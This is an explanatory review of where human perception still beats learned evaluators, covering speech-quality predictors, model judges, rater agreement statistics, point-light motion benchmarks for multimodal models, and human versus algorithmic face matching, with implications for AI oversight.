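# Where human perception still outperforms learned evaluators, and what that means for AI oversight

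## How human and learned evaluators are compared

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or classifies an output in place of a person. Developers use learned evaluators because AI systems now produce text, speech, images and video far faster than people can check them. They use the scores in oversight, which means checking what an AI system does during training or use so that faults can be found and corrected. Some faults that are obvious to any human observer don't change a learned evaluator's score.

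Each Japanese word has a pattern of high and low pitch, and the wrong pattern can turn it into a different word. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) had a speech synthesiser swap the pattern in most phrases. Native listeners' average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.16 on a five-point scale, while the ratings from six automatic scorers each changed by no more than 0.1. But in *PASQA*, Kawamura, Shirahata and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on speech with deliberate accent errors, and it ranked clips by the severity of those errors with high accuracy.

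### What the evaluators take in and return

The six scorers in that experiment are quality predictors that estimate a recording's mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. *LDNet* (2021) describes the basic training method, in which the developer gives the network a speech sample and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the sample's mean rating. Because that rating doesn't identify what listeners objected to, the predictor learns only how much they objected overall. It also can learn only from faults that occur in its training recordings. Two of the six were trained on noisy or damaged recordings that included no synthetic speech.

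A model judge is a general-purpose language, vision-language or audio-language model that grades an item by following written instructions. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 vision-language models whole video clips and a list of named physics errors, and each model scored the severity of every error on the list from 0 to 5. Developers use scores like these to rank video generators, filter training data and supply reward signals. They can change what a judge looks for by writing a new prompt, whereas a quality predictor would need a new set of ratings.

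A reward model learns from human preferences, typically records of which of two outputs a person liked better, and developers then use its scores to train another model. Errors in the scores are serious because training pushes the other model toward whatever scores highly, including outputs with faults the reward model missed. Face-recognition networks have a narrower task. They take two photographs and return a number for how alike the faces are.

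Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight in training, evaluation and deployment still ultimately relies on human judgement. People's preferences shape the reward in training, their labels provide the reference answers for many tests, and in deployment somebody has to decide whether a flagged action was harmful.

### Two kinds of ground truth

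Scoring an evaluator requires a ground truth to compare its answers with. For some tasks, this is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether two photographs show the same person, so a person and a network can each be wrong.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, tested several groups of people and ten networks on 20 difficult pairs of faces from a 2018 proficiency test for forensic examiners. They used a measure on which guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Novices averaged 76.2%, the networks 87.6%, super-recognisers (people who score far above average on tests of face recognition) 88.0%, and trained forensic examiners 91.0%. Forensic laboratories, where between two and seven staff agreed on an answer, reached 97.4%. Novices did worse than the networks and laboratories did better, while the differences among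 networks, super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant. The networks are old by now and the ranking may well have changed, but novices, individual experts and laboratories would still need to be compared with networks separately.

Perceived quality, such as how natural a voice sounds, has no ground truth beyond people's average judgement. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) bases its analysis on this idea, defining the true quality of a clip as the value that the average vote approaches as the number of votes grows. By this definition, listeners as a group cannot be wrong about naturalness, but a single listener or a model can be wrong by giving a rating far from the average.

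A model can predict the average human rating better than most individual raters do. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) scored the fluency of 130 English learners by combining measurements of pauses and speaking rate with one language model's grade. About 80 trained raters had already scored each speech. The combined score correlated at 0.82 with the raters' average, a higher correlation than 81% of the individual raters achieved. Individual raters have their own habits and lapses. Averaging cancels most of these, and a decent model of the average has none of them. The result comes from a single author, who works at a company, and one collection of speeches, but the explanation doesn't depend on either.

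What "humans beat the model" means depends on the target. For faces, it means that people came closer to a fact. For speech quality, it means that the model failed to predict people's ratings because its scores don't track something that affects those ratings, such as a misplaced accent.

Comparing evaluators is harder when a factual question has no answer key and raters' labels have to stand in for the facts. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of items. A perfect classifier then agrees with them on 90%. A classifier that repeats all their mistakes and makes its own on another 10% of items also agrees with them on 90%, but its true accuracy is only 80%. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers. It could if the classifier's errors were assumed to be independent of the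 raters', but Resnick and colleagues think that assumption is generally unsafe.

### Sensitivity, criterion and prevalence

Much of oversight consists of deciding whether to pass an item or flag it. Flagging a faulty item is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. A detector that flags everything has a 100% hit rate, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that every item gives off some amount of evidence of a fault, that faulty items give off more on average, and that the detector flags whatever passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and from sound ones, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. With hit rate H and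 false-alarm rate F, the standard estimators, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Both formulas assume that the evidence has the same bell-shaped spread in the two groups. A positive c indicates reluctance to flag and a negative c readiness.

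A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.2, since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The negative c means the detector is slightly biased toward flagging.

The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty item above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the detector above would have an AUC of 0.93. Researchers can also compute an AUC for people who answer on a graded scale. The percentages from the face test are AUCs that Towler and colleagues computed from answers on a scale from −5 (different people) to 5 (same person).

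Evaluators with the same AUC can differ greatly in how readily they answer "same person". In that test, super-recognisers were strongly biased toward that answer, with a criterion of −1.08, while forensic examiners had almost no bias, with a criterion of −0.10. Where a wrong "same person" answer can help convict someone, this bias may matter more than a few points of AUC.

Model judges have criteria as well, and incidental features of an item can shift them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied how detailed an account of the checking accompanied each recommendation, and whether each customer review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations regardless of the account. But in the most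 susceptible model, rejections of correct recommendations (false alarms) rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced such rejections but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a shift of criterion. Hit rates so close to 100% leave d′ poorly determined, so the rise in false alarms is better established than this interpretation, and measuring only hits would have missed it.

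It is also unsafe to assume that changing a model's settings shifts only its criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, works like the rewards and penalties that shift a human observer's criterion. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased the AUC.

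Neither d′ nor AUC depends on prevalence, the share of items in a stream that are faulty. They are therefore good for comparing detectors, but on their own they can't predict how many flags a reviewer will have to check or what share of them will be right. In a stream of 10,000 items of which 1% are faulty, the detector with 90% hits and 20% false alarms catches 90 of the 100 faulty items and also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about one flag in 23 is right. With a stricter criterion, a larger share of flags is right but more faulty items are missed. The table shows this trade-off at different thresholds, with d′ fixed at 2.12.

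| False-alarm rate | Faulty items caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 68 | 495 | 12% |
| 1% | 42 | 99 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 10 | 63% |

None of the rows shows a satisfactory result. To catch 90 faulty items and have half of all flags right, the detector would need a d′ of about 3.6. Accuracy is also a misleading measure here, because the detector in the top row is right on 80.1% of items, while one that never flags anything is right on 99%. People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so their hit rate on a test set that is half faulty may not carry over to a real stream of items.

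### How far raters agree

Where average opinion is the target, the ground truth is itself a measurement with noise in it, and the noise limits how well anything can agree with it. Pieper and Voran, who work at a US government telecommunications laboratory, derive the limit by imagining a predictor that knows the true quality of every clip. Its correlation with the MOS from n listeners per clip would be

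ρ = √[(V − v/n) / V]

where V is the variance of the MOS across clips and v is the average variance among votes on the same clip. More listeners raise the limit. More disagreement lowers it, and so does a set of clips that are all of similar quality. Across 18 listening and viewing tests the limit ran from 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest value belongs to a speech test with about 3.5 votes per clip and unusually divided listeners.

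A correlation of 0.85 could thus be nearly perfect on one test and mediocre on another. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) uses a similar limit to separate a predictor's errors from inconsistency in the human ratings. One speech-quality predictor correlated with listeners at 0.87 over a whole dataset, against a limit of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 against a limit of 0.70. Less consistent ratings explain part of that drop, and the predictor's errors explain the rest. In some datasets, the ratings are so inconsistent that they can hardly support a comparison. When Cumlin split the ratings of SOMOS, a collection of some 20,000 synthetic speech clips, into halves, the halves correlated at only about 0.3, and even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate at only roughly 0.5 with either half.

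Correlation also misses constant differences in scoring. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point lower than the human raters correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore adds Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of items on which two raters give the same score and e is the share expected by chance. Pairs of humans in that study reached a kappa of 0.801, and a model judge has to come near this figure to count as humanlike.

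Human baselines vary considerably by task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites reports that people choosing the better of two chatbot answers agreed with each other 81% of the time on one set of test questions and 66% on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote. On repeated runs, the paper's own model judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76%. High self-agreement is weak evidence of quality, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with itself every time.

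### One rater, a panel, an expert

"Human performance" can refer to any of these, and the choice can decide the result. In Uehara's data, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others has a mean of 0.62 across raters, and is 0.73 for the median rater and 0.88 for the best. The automatic score's correlation of 0.82 is higher than the first two figures but lower than the third. A rough calculation from Uehara's reliability figures suggests that the average of four or more raters would also exceed it.

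Resnick and colleagues turn this into a general measure, rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of raters whose combined judgement does as well as the classifier. A classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments had a rater equivalence of 4.2, which rose to 7.6 after they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A classifier of news credibility had a rater equivalence of 0.48, so asking one person about every second item would have been as informative. The measure is more informative than the label "human-level" and shows which humans were in the comparison.

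Pooling people from different backgrounds does not remove the problem. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a model judge to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowd's. Carelessness does not explain the crowd's result, because each crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the crowd's well (about 0.62). The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which was what was being tested. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw one another's scores before a second round, so the cause of the disagreement remains open. Both panels would have passed checks of rater consistency, but a judge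 validated on one would have looked worthless on the other.

Comparisons on factual tasks need the same care. Shi and colleagues compared a model with a small panel of non-experts on 3,957 safety-related questions. The most common answer among the panel's three online raters was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for the model. These totals are close, but the panel was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. People and a model together could therefore be more accurate than the better of the two alone, which is called complementarity.

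Formal tests of whether a model can replace human raters also depend on a choice of comparator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn and approves it if it beats at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead checks whether the members of a mixed panel of people and a model agree with each other about as well as those of an all-human panel, and often needs only around 100 items to decide. A pass means little when the people hardly agree with each other, and the test cannot detect errors that the model and the people share.

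## Recognising living movement

In 1973, the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed viewers point-light displays, films in which only dots on a moving body's joints are visible. Ten to twelve dots gave them a compelling impression of someone walking, running or dancing.

These films show no skin, clothing or scenery, so viewers have only the arrangement of the dots and the way it changes. This makes them a good test of whether a model can recognise movement itself, whereas in an ordinary video of a football match it could name the sport from the ball and the grass. The researcher also knows what the actor did, so answers can be checked against that rather than against average opinion.

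### What people see in the dots

People can do more than name the action. The review *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* lists studies in which viewers judged the gender, emotion, personality and identity of the person behind the dots. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, add intentions and social interactions to the list. Some of these judgements are easier to check than others. Researchers can confirm whether a viewer has correctly identified a friend, but viewers who agree about a stranger's personality may all be wrong.

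A point-light display contains two sources of information: the path of each dot, such as the swing of an ankle, and the body shape that the dots form together. Researchers separate these sources by altering the display, and *Biological Motion Processing in Schizotypic and Autistic Traits* (Pilz, 2013) describes how. A scrambled walker keeps the motion of every dot but puts the dots in the wrong places, which destroys the shape of the body. In a random-position walker, the dots jump to new places along the limbs in every frame, so the body keeps its shape but no dot tracks a fixed point on a limb.

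*Contribution of coherent motion to the perception of biological motion* used such displays to compare people with schizophrenia and healthy adults. Both groups reported which way each walker was heading. The table gives the healthy adults' results.

| Display | Motion of each dot | Shape of the body | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walker | kept | kept | 98% |
| Scrambled walker | kept | lost | 61% |
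| Random-position walker | lost | kept | 97% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the motion of single dots helped only slightly, while the changing shape of the body was nearly sufficient. Johansson had explained the effect by the dots' motions relative to one another, but this result and evidence from patients both count against the idea that viewers need those motions. *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations* cites several studies of people with severe deficits in motion perception, some of whom could still recognise point-light figures.

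Motion can also be enough for people to recognise an activity when shape is missing. Kumar and Giese (*Appearance-free Action Recognition*, 2026) turned ordinary videos of five activities, such as push-ups and lunges, into moving dots, with almost no shape visible in any single frame. Their 22 participants had practised only on ordinary videos, yet they chose the right activity 79% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People can evidently use either shape or motion, depending on which is available.

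Turning a walker made of dots upside down makes it harder to recognise, although every dot keeps its position and motion relative to the others. Viewers therefore rely on more than this geometry, presumably on their familiarity with upright bodies. They cope better with clutter, and can still find a walker among extra dots that move like its own, even though no single dot distinguishes it.

People can judge which way a walker is heading in about half a second, but longer displays help. They keep accumulating information for up to three seconds, about eight times as long as for simple motion. Han and colleagues asked 88 people online to choose among ten actions, and with six dots they were right 86% of the time. When the researchers kept only three frames, spread evenly over the clip, accuracy fell but stayed above 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. Playing the frames backwards or in random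 order also lowered accuracy.

### Evidence from newborns

Part of this ability needs no practice, at least in birds. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched and reared chicks in darkness, then showed them point-light films. The chicks preferred to approach the dots that moved like an animal. A point-light cat attracted them as much as a point-light hen, so the preference is for animal movement in general.

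The evidence on human newborns is more mixed. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reviews research in which two-day-old babies looked longer at a point-light chicken than at a rigidly moving object or an upside-down walker. The babies showed no preference between a normal walker and a scrambled one. This suggests that they respond to the motion of the dots but not yet to the shape of the body.

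This early preference doesn't grow steadily. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* found that two-month-olds spent 46.5% of their looking time on an upright walker, which is no preference. The figure was 56% at three months and 64% at two years. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) found the opposite preference in four-day-olds shown single moving dots, and suggest that the babies may have been surprised by the unnatural movement. If longer looking can mean either attraction or surprise, it shows that babies notice a difference but doesn't show how they interpret it.

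Adults seeing their first point-light display have already spent years watching people move, and they may also have an inherited sensitivity to living movement. Their position therefore differs from that of a model that has never seen such a display, even if neither has been trained on dots.

### How much of the available information people use

People can perceive better than a model and still use the available information inefficiently. An ideal observer, a mathematical procedure that makes the best possible use of the information in a display, provides an absolute standard. Tjan and Liu replicated an earlier finding that people fall far below this standard when they judge a walker's direction, and found the same when people only had to detect a walker.

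In the earlier experiment, from 2008, observers watched a walker for about half a second under flickering visual noise and reported whether it was heading left or right. The walker was either a full silhouette or 13 dots, and its position varied slightly between trials. The ideal observer has clean copies of both films. For each direction i it computes

L(i) = Σₖ exp[ −Σⱼ (Dⱼ − Sᵢⱼₖ)² / 2σ² ]

where Dⱼ is the contrast of pixel j in the noisy film, Sᵢⱼₖ is its contrast in the clean film for direction i with the walker at position k, and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then chooses the direction with the larger L. Pixels here are counted across all the frames, so the procedure treats the film as one large picture.

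The experimenters measured the contrast energy E that each observer needed to be right 71% of the time. Contrast energy expresses how strongly the walker stands out from its background. Efficiency is then

η = E(ideal) / E(human)

and it averaged about 2.5% for silhouettes and 0.4% for dots. With dots, people needed roughly 250 times as much contrast energy as the ideal observer. The ideal observer needed about the same amount for both displays, so the dots carried as much information for this task as the silhouette did, and people were worse at extracting it. A further experiment traced the difference to fine spatial detail, which makes up more of the dot display and which human vision uses poorly.

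The main experiment had only four observers, two of them experimenters, and tested a narrow task. The ideal observer also knows both films pixel by pixel, an advantage no ordinary viewer has. Even so, the result leaves room for performance far better than that of humans, which a suitable network could in principle achieve.

### General-purpose models on point-light displays

General-purpose models have so far done badly. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) introduced ActPLD, a benchmark built from motion-capture recordings, with 158 films of a single actor and 70 of social interactions. The actions range from walking and mopping a floor to high-fives and quarrels. Six models had to choose the action from three options and, separately, the actor's intention. They also described the films, and Gemini 2.5 Pro,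 one of the six, judged whether each description matched the right answer.

On the single-actor films, people were right 93% of the time, while the models' average scores ranged from 34% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 40% for GPT-4o. On the social films, the models' averages ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the paper gives people's accuracy as 93.5% in one place and 96.5% in another.

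Those averages combine the three-choice questions with the descriptions, and only the questions have a guessing rate of 33%. The table shows results for the questions only.

| Model | One actor: action | One actor: intention | Social: action | Social: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41% | 37% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 44% | 33% | 39% |
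| GPT-5 | 41% | 37% | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 31% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37% | 46% | 27% | 34% |

A model that guessed on 158 films would usually score between about 26% and 41%. Only two of the twelve single-actor scores are clearly above that range. On the 70 social films, only Gemini's 48% is above the corresponding range. The paper describes the models as slightly better than chance, but for most of them the data don't show a clear difference from guessing.

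The human results come from only two people, enough to show that the films are recognisable but too few to show much about how people vary. The larger problem is that the researchers gave the models only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each film, at 128 by 128 pixels, and tried a different stretch if the answer was uninformative. At 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, in which a slow action barely changes. For Gemini, they pasted the eight frames into one picture, so the model also had to infer that the picture showed a sequence. Han and colleagues' participants also lost much of their accuracy when they had only a few frames, even though those frames came from the whole clip. ActPLD therefore can't show whether the models failed because they couldn't perceive movement or because they were given too little of it.

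*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes a related demonstration using still pictures of point-light figures. Gemini 2.0 failed to recognise a person even when the limb positions were exaggerated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but even a small rotation of a picture could disrupt recognition, and one model described a slightly rotated figure as a constellation. These are illustrative examples rather than a measured error rate, and they concern shape in a single image, not movement.

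The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test to tell people from bots. The benchmark includes 200 three-second point-light films with six possible answers. In one version of the experiment, the models received ten frames per second, or about 30 per film, which largely answers the objection about ActPLD's eight frames. Thirty people provided the human baseline on a sample of the films.

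People identified every action correctly when the screen showed only the actor's dots. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 33.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 32.5% and GPT-5.4 27.0%, where guessing gives 16.7%. When Zhang and colleagues added drifting background dots, people still scored 98.8% and no model exceeded 23%. Without the background, most of the models read words made of dots perfectly, and they identified between 60% and 79% of rotating objects, so they had no general difficulty with dots or with the answer format. But an action, unlike a word or an object, often can't be recognised from a single frame.

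Correcting for guessing makes scores from tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. The corrected score is (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is accuracy and g is the guessing rate. For naming single-actor actions in ActPLD, the best model's corrected score is 12% and people's is 90%. In the 2026 test, the best model's is 20% and people's is 100%. The tests use different actions and wrong answers, so the rise from 12% to 20% is weak evidence of progress, but these differences cannot explain such a large gap between people and models. There appear to be no point-light results for newer models, so the size of the gap in late 2026 is unknown.

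### Networks built for motion

Specialised networks come much closer to human performance. Han and colleagues' network, the Motion Perceiver, divides each frame into patches and estimates how matching patches move from frame to frame. It compares these movements with a small set of typical patterns learned in training, called flow snapshot neurons. A parallel pathway adds up the motion in each of four directions, regardless of the order of the frames. The network combines both results to classify the action.

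After training on ordinary videos alone, the Motion Perceiver recognised 69% of the six-dot displays, while people recognised 86%. Three conventional video networks scored between 10% and 16%, although they were right on at least 90% of ordinary videos. An enhanced version of the Motion Perceiver performed about as well as people. This test had only ten possible actions. On another dataset with 60 actions, the original version recognised only 20% of six-dot displays, and the conventional networks scored below 7%.

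Training the network on the dots raised its accuracy to 95%, which is higher than people's, but it then recognised only 55% of ordinary videos. Across ordinary videos, six-dot displays and displays with randomly placed dots, the retrained network averaged 74% and people averaged 88%. People's advantage here is that they can handle all three without retraining, since a network can already outperform people on any one of them.

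Kumar and Giese obtained a similar improvement with a network that has one pathway for appearance and another for motion. The motion pathway includes a filter that suppresses points moving in a different direction from their neighbours. This imitates the human tendency to see things that move together as one object. The table compares accuracy on ordinary videos and on two versions without visible shape, one made of dense noise and the other of sparse dots that keep appearing at random.

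| | Ordinary video | Dense noise | Sparse dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 84% | 79% |
| Full network | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| Network without the filter | 96% | 61% | 33% |
| MViTv2, a standard video network | 100% | 27% | 21% |

The standard network was perfect on ordinary video but close to the 20% guessing rate on sparse dots, so its high accuracy on realistic clips did not reveal the failure. The filter accounts for most of the improvement on sparse dots. The remaining gap of 15 points is approximate because people saw a selected subset of the clips and may have learned during the test.

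### Scoring generated movement

Developers of animation systems need evaluators that can detect when a movement looks wrong, which is a different task from naming an action. The automatic scores they use don't always match viewers' judgments. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) compares V2M, which derives body movement from generated video, with a motion generator called Kimodo. Across three experiments, 43 people judged V2M's movement more natural in 72%, 75% and 61% of comparisons, while automatic measures of motion quality gave mixed results. The study used only 26 pairs of animations, and the researchers were testing their own system, but a developer with only the automatic measures would have had no clear reason to prefer V2M.

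Other evaluators score how well a movement matches a written description. *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?* (2026) tests how much six of them rely on the wording of a caption rather than the movement. Each evaluator scores a correct caption and an altered one, both for the movement described and, as a control, for an unrelated movement that gives no reason to score either caption higher. Evaluators often scored one caption higher even in the control, so part of their apparent accuracy came from the wording. An evaluator could be highly accurate on the original test and still have a strong preference of this kind, which only the control revealed.

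Human judgements offer a more direct standard. The GENEA challenges use human ratings to compare systems that generate gestures to accompany speech, and BioMotion Arena has people choose between point-light animations generated by language models. MotionCritic is a scorer trained on people's judgements of generated movement. Such a scorer can learn what viewers dislike without anyone defining it, but it still depends on which faults appear in its training examples, as the speech-quality predictors did with misplaced accents.

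## Recognising faces and spotting synthetic ones

The term "face recognition" often covers at least three tasks: detecting a face in a picture, deciding whether two pictures show the same person, and judging whether a picture is a photograph or was made by an image generator. People detect faces within a fraction of a second, vary enormously in how well they match strangers' faces, and without training often do worse than chance at spotting synthetic ones.

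### Noticing a face

Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe (2010), in *Fast saccades toward faces*, flashed two photographs side by side and asked viewers to look at the one containing a face. The earliest eye movements that reliably went to the correct side began 100 to 110 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, and the average was about 140. In an earlier experiment where the target was an animal, the earliest reliable movements took 120 to 130 milliseconds. Viewers could not fully control the response to faces. When they were told to look at a vehicle shown beside a face, their fastest eye movements still tended to go to the face.

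A tenth of a second is too short to compare features carefully, so the result concerns noticing faces, not recognising people. People also have little advantage over machines here, since software has long found faces in photographs routinely. To prepare the experiment in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) used a free software library to locate 68 points on each face.

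People tend to see a face as a whole rather than as a set of separate features, which psychologists call holistic processing. Young, Hellawell and Hay demonstrated this in 1987 by joining the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. Viewers were slower to name the person in the top half when the halves were aligned than when they were offset, because the aligned halves looked like a new person.

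Turning a face upside down leaves every feature intact but makes the person much harder to recognise. Yin reported in 1969 that inversion harms the recognition of faces more than that of other objects people usually see upright, such as houses. The usual explanation is that viewers can no longer process the face as a whole and have to work from the features one by one. But holistic processing also makes it difficult to assess a single feature without influence from the rest of the face, which matters to anyone who compares photographs for a living.

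### Matching strangers

Most people think they are good with faces because they easily recognise the people they know. *Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which British viewers had to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities into one pile per person. The viewers did not know the celebrities and typically made seven or eight piles. Dutch viewers, who did know them, almost always made two. Familiarity evidently teaches people how much a particular face can change with lighting, age and expression. Passport officers and police analysts usually compare strangers, so they lack this knowledge.

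Some people match strangers' faces far better than others. Besides the test described earlier, Towler and colleagues gave seven super-recognisers two tests that imitate professional work. On difficult pairs of images showing face and body, super-recognisers scored 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. On the other test, modelled on passport staff checking a list of possible matches from face-recognition software, super-recognisers scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant, but with only seven super-recognisers, a real difference of that size would have been easy to miss.

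Forensic examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy, examiners through training and super-recognisers through natural ability. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), both groups rated pairs of faces from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person). Examiners used the whole scale and agreed more with one another, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Examiners can therefore give a court intermediate judgements, such as "+1", that super-recognisers seldom provide.

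Examiners also seem to depend less on holistic processing. In a 2015 study involving the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), White and colleagues tested examiners and students on upright and inverted faces, and inversion impaired the examiners less. The examiners also beat the algorithms of the time, but the comparison favoured people because, according to Biometric Update's *Accuracy of facial recognition experts confirmed by researchers*, it used pictures that algorithms found difficult.

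The 2026 experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows that specialists may need to see only a little of a face to identify it. Each of 27 specialists saw full photographs of two similar-looking people and a fully covered third photograph of one of them. The specialists uncovered the third photograph one feature at a time and named the match when they were ready. They earned 100 points for a correct answer, lost 200 for a wrong one, and lost 30 for each feature they uncovered after the first.

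Specialists who could choose which feature to uncover decided after just one on 76% of trials, and they usually chose the ears. In another version, a program set the order. Specialists decided after one feature on 55% of trials when the program began with the features that differed most between the two people, and on 35% when it began with the most similar ones, so they could tell when they had seen enough. Across both versions, decisions based on ears alone were right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Decisions based on foreheads alone were about as accurate, but there were far fewer of these trials, and specialists rarely chose foreheads.

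One of the two people was always a match, whereas in a real case neither may be, and the experiment had no untrained participants for comparison. Still, it shows that specialists can match faces without seeing them whole. Untrained people may also benefit from working feature by feature. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which viewers rated the similarity of eleven features before answering. This made them more accurate on pairs of images of the same person, but not on pairs of different people.

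### Examiners and algorithms

The best-known comparison of people and algorithms is now dated. Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave examiners, super-recognisers, untrained students and others 20 very difficult pairs of faces, and ran four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs. The median AUC was 0.68 for students, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.93 for examiners. The 2015 algorithm scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best 2017 algorithm scored 0.96, above the median examiner.

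The researchers also tested fusion, or combining separate judgements into one. They converted the algorithm's similarity score to the examiners' seven-point scale and averaged the two numbers. Suppose two photographs show different people, but an examiner leans slightly towards a match and gives +1, while the algorithm gives −3. The average is −1, which correctly indicates different people. Fusion helps when the judges make different mistakes and are less confident when they are wrong.

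One examiner combined with the best algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0. This was better than the algorithm alone or two examiners together, as Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* also reported. The test had only 20 pairs, so a larger one might not reproduce the perfect score. Forensic Magazine's *Who is Better at Face Recognition* reports that Phillips later presented work in which combining an examiner with an algorithm again gave the best results.

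This kind of fusion keeps the judgements independent. In practice, though, a reviewer often sees the algorithm's proposed match first, which can influence their answer. This can happen even when two people must confirm a match, as the EU's AI Act requires in certain cases.

Algorithms have continued to improve. In NIST's current identification tests, an algorithm searches a large gallery for the person in a given photograph. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) summarises IDEMIA's August results, which include first place in every mugshot test, one of which used a gallery of 12 million people. On visa photographs, IDEMIA reported over 40% fewer errors than with its 2025 entry. According to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026), the leading algorithms are also getting closer in accuracy, and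 by September a little-known American developer had joined the leaders.

These tests compare algorithms only with each other, and a person could not search 12 million faces. The tests show steady progress, but not how far current algorithms are ahead of an examiner on a difficult pair of faces. There is less doubt about ordinary viewers. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) states that typical people are now worse at face matching than the best algorithms, and that a human reviewer can introduce errors.

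*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence on who could still help an algorithm. It compared six commercial and open-source systems with nearly 4,000 people who had taken a standard test of face recognition. People who scored higher were much more likely to match the algorithms in judging which faces were similar. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and the pattern varied between systems.

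*Trade-off between performance and human-like perception in face recognition models* reports that models that were better at recognising faces often diverged from people's ratings of how alike faces look. This may be compatible with the earlier findings. If skilled recognisers judge faces the way good algorithms do and most people don't, a better algorithm could agree more with the experts and less with the average person.

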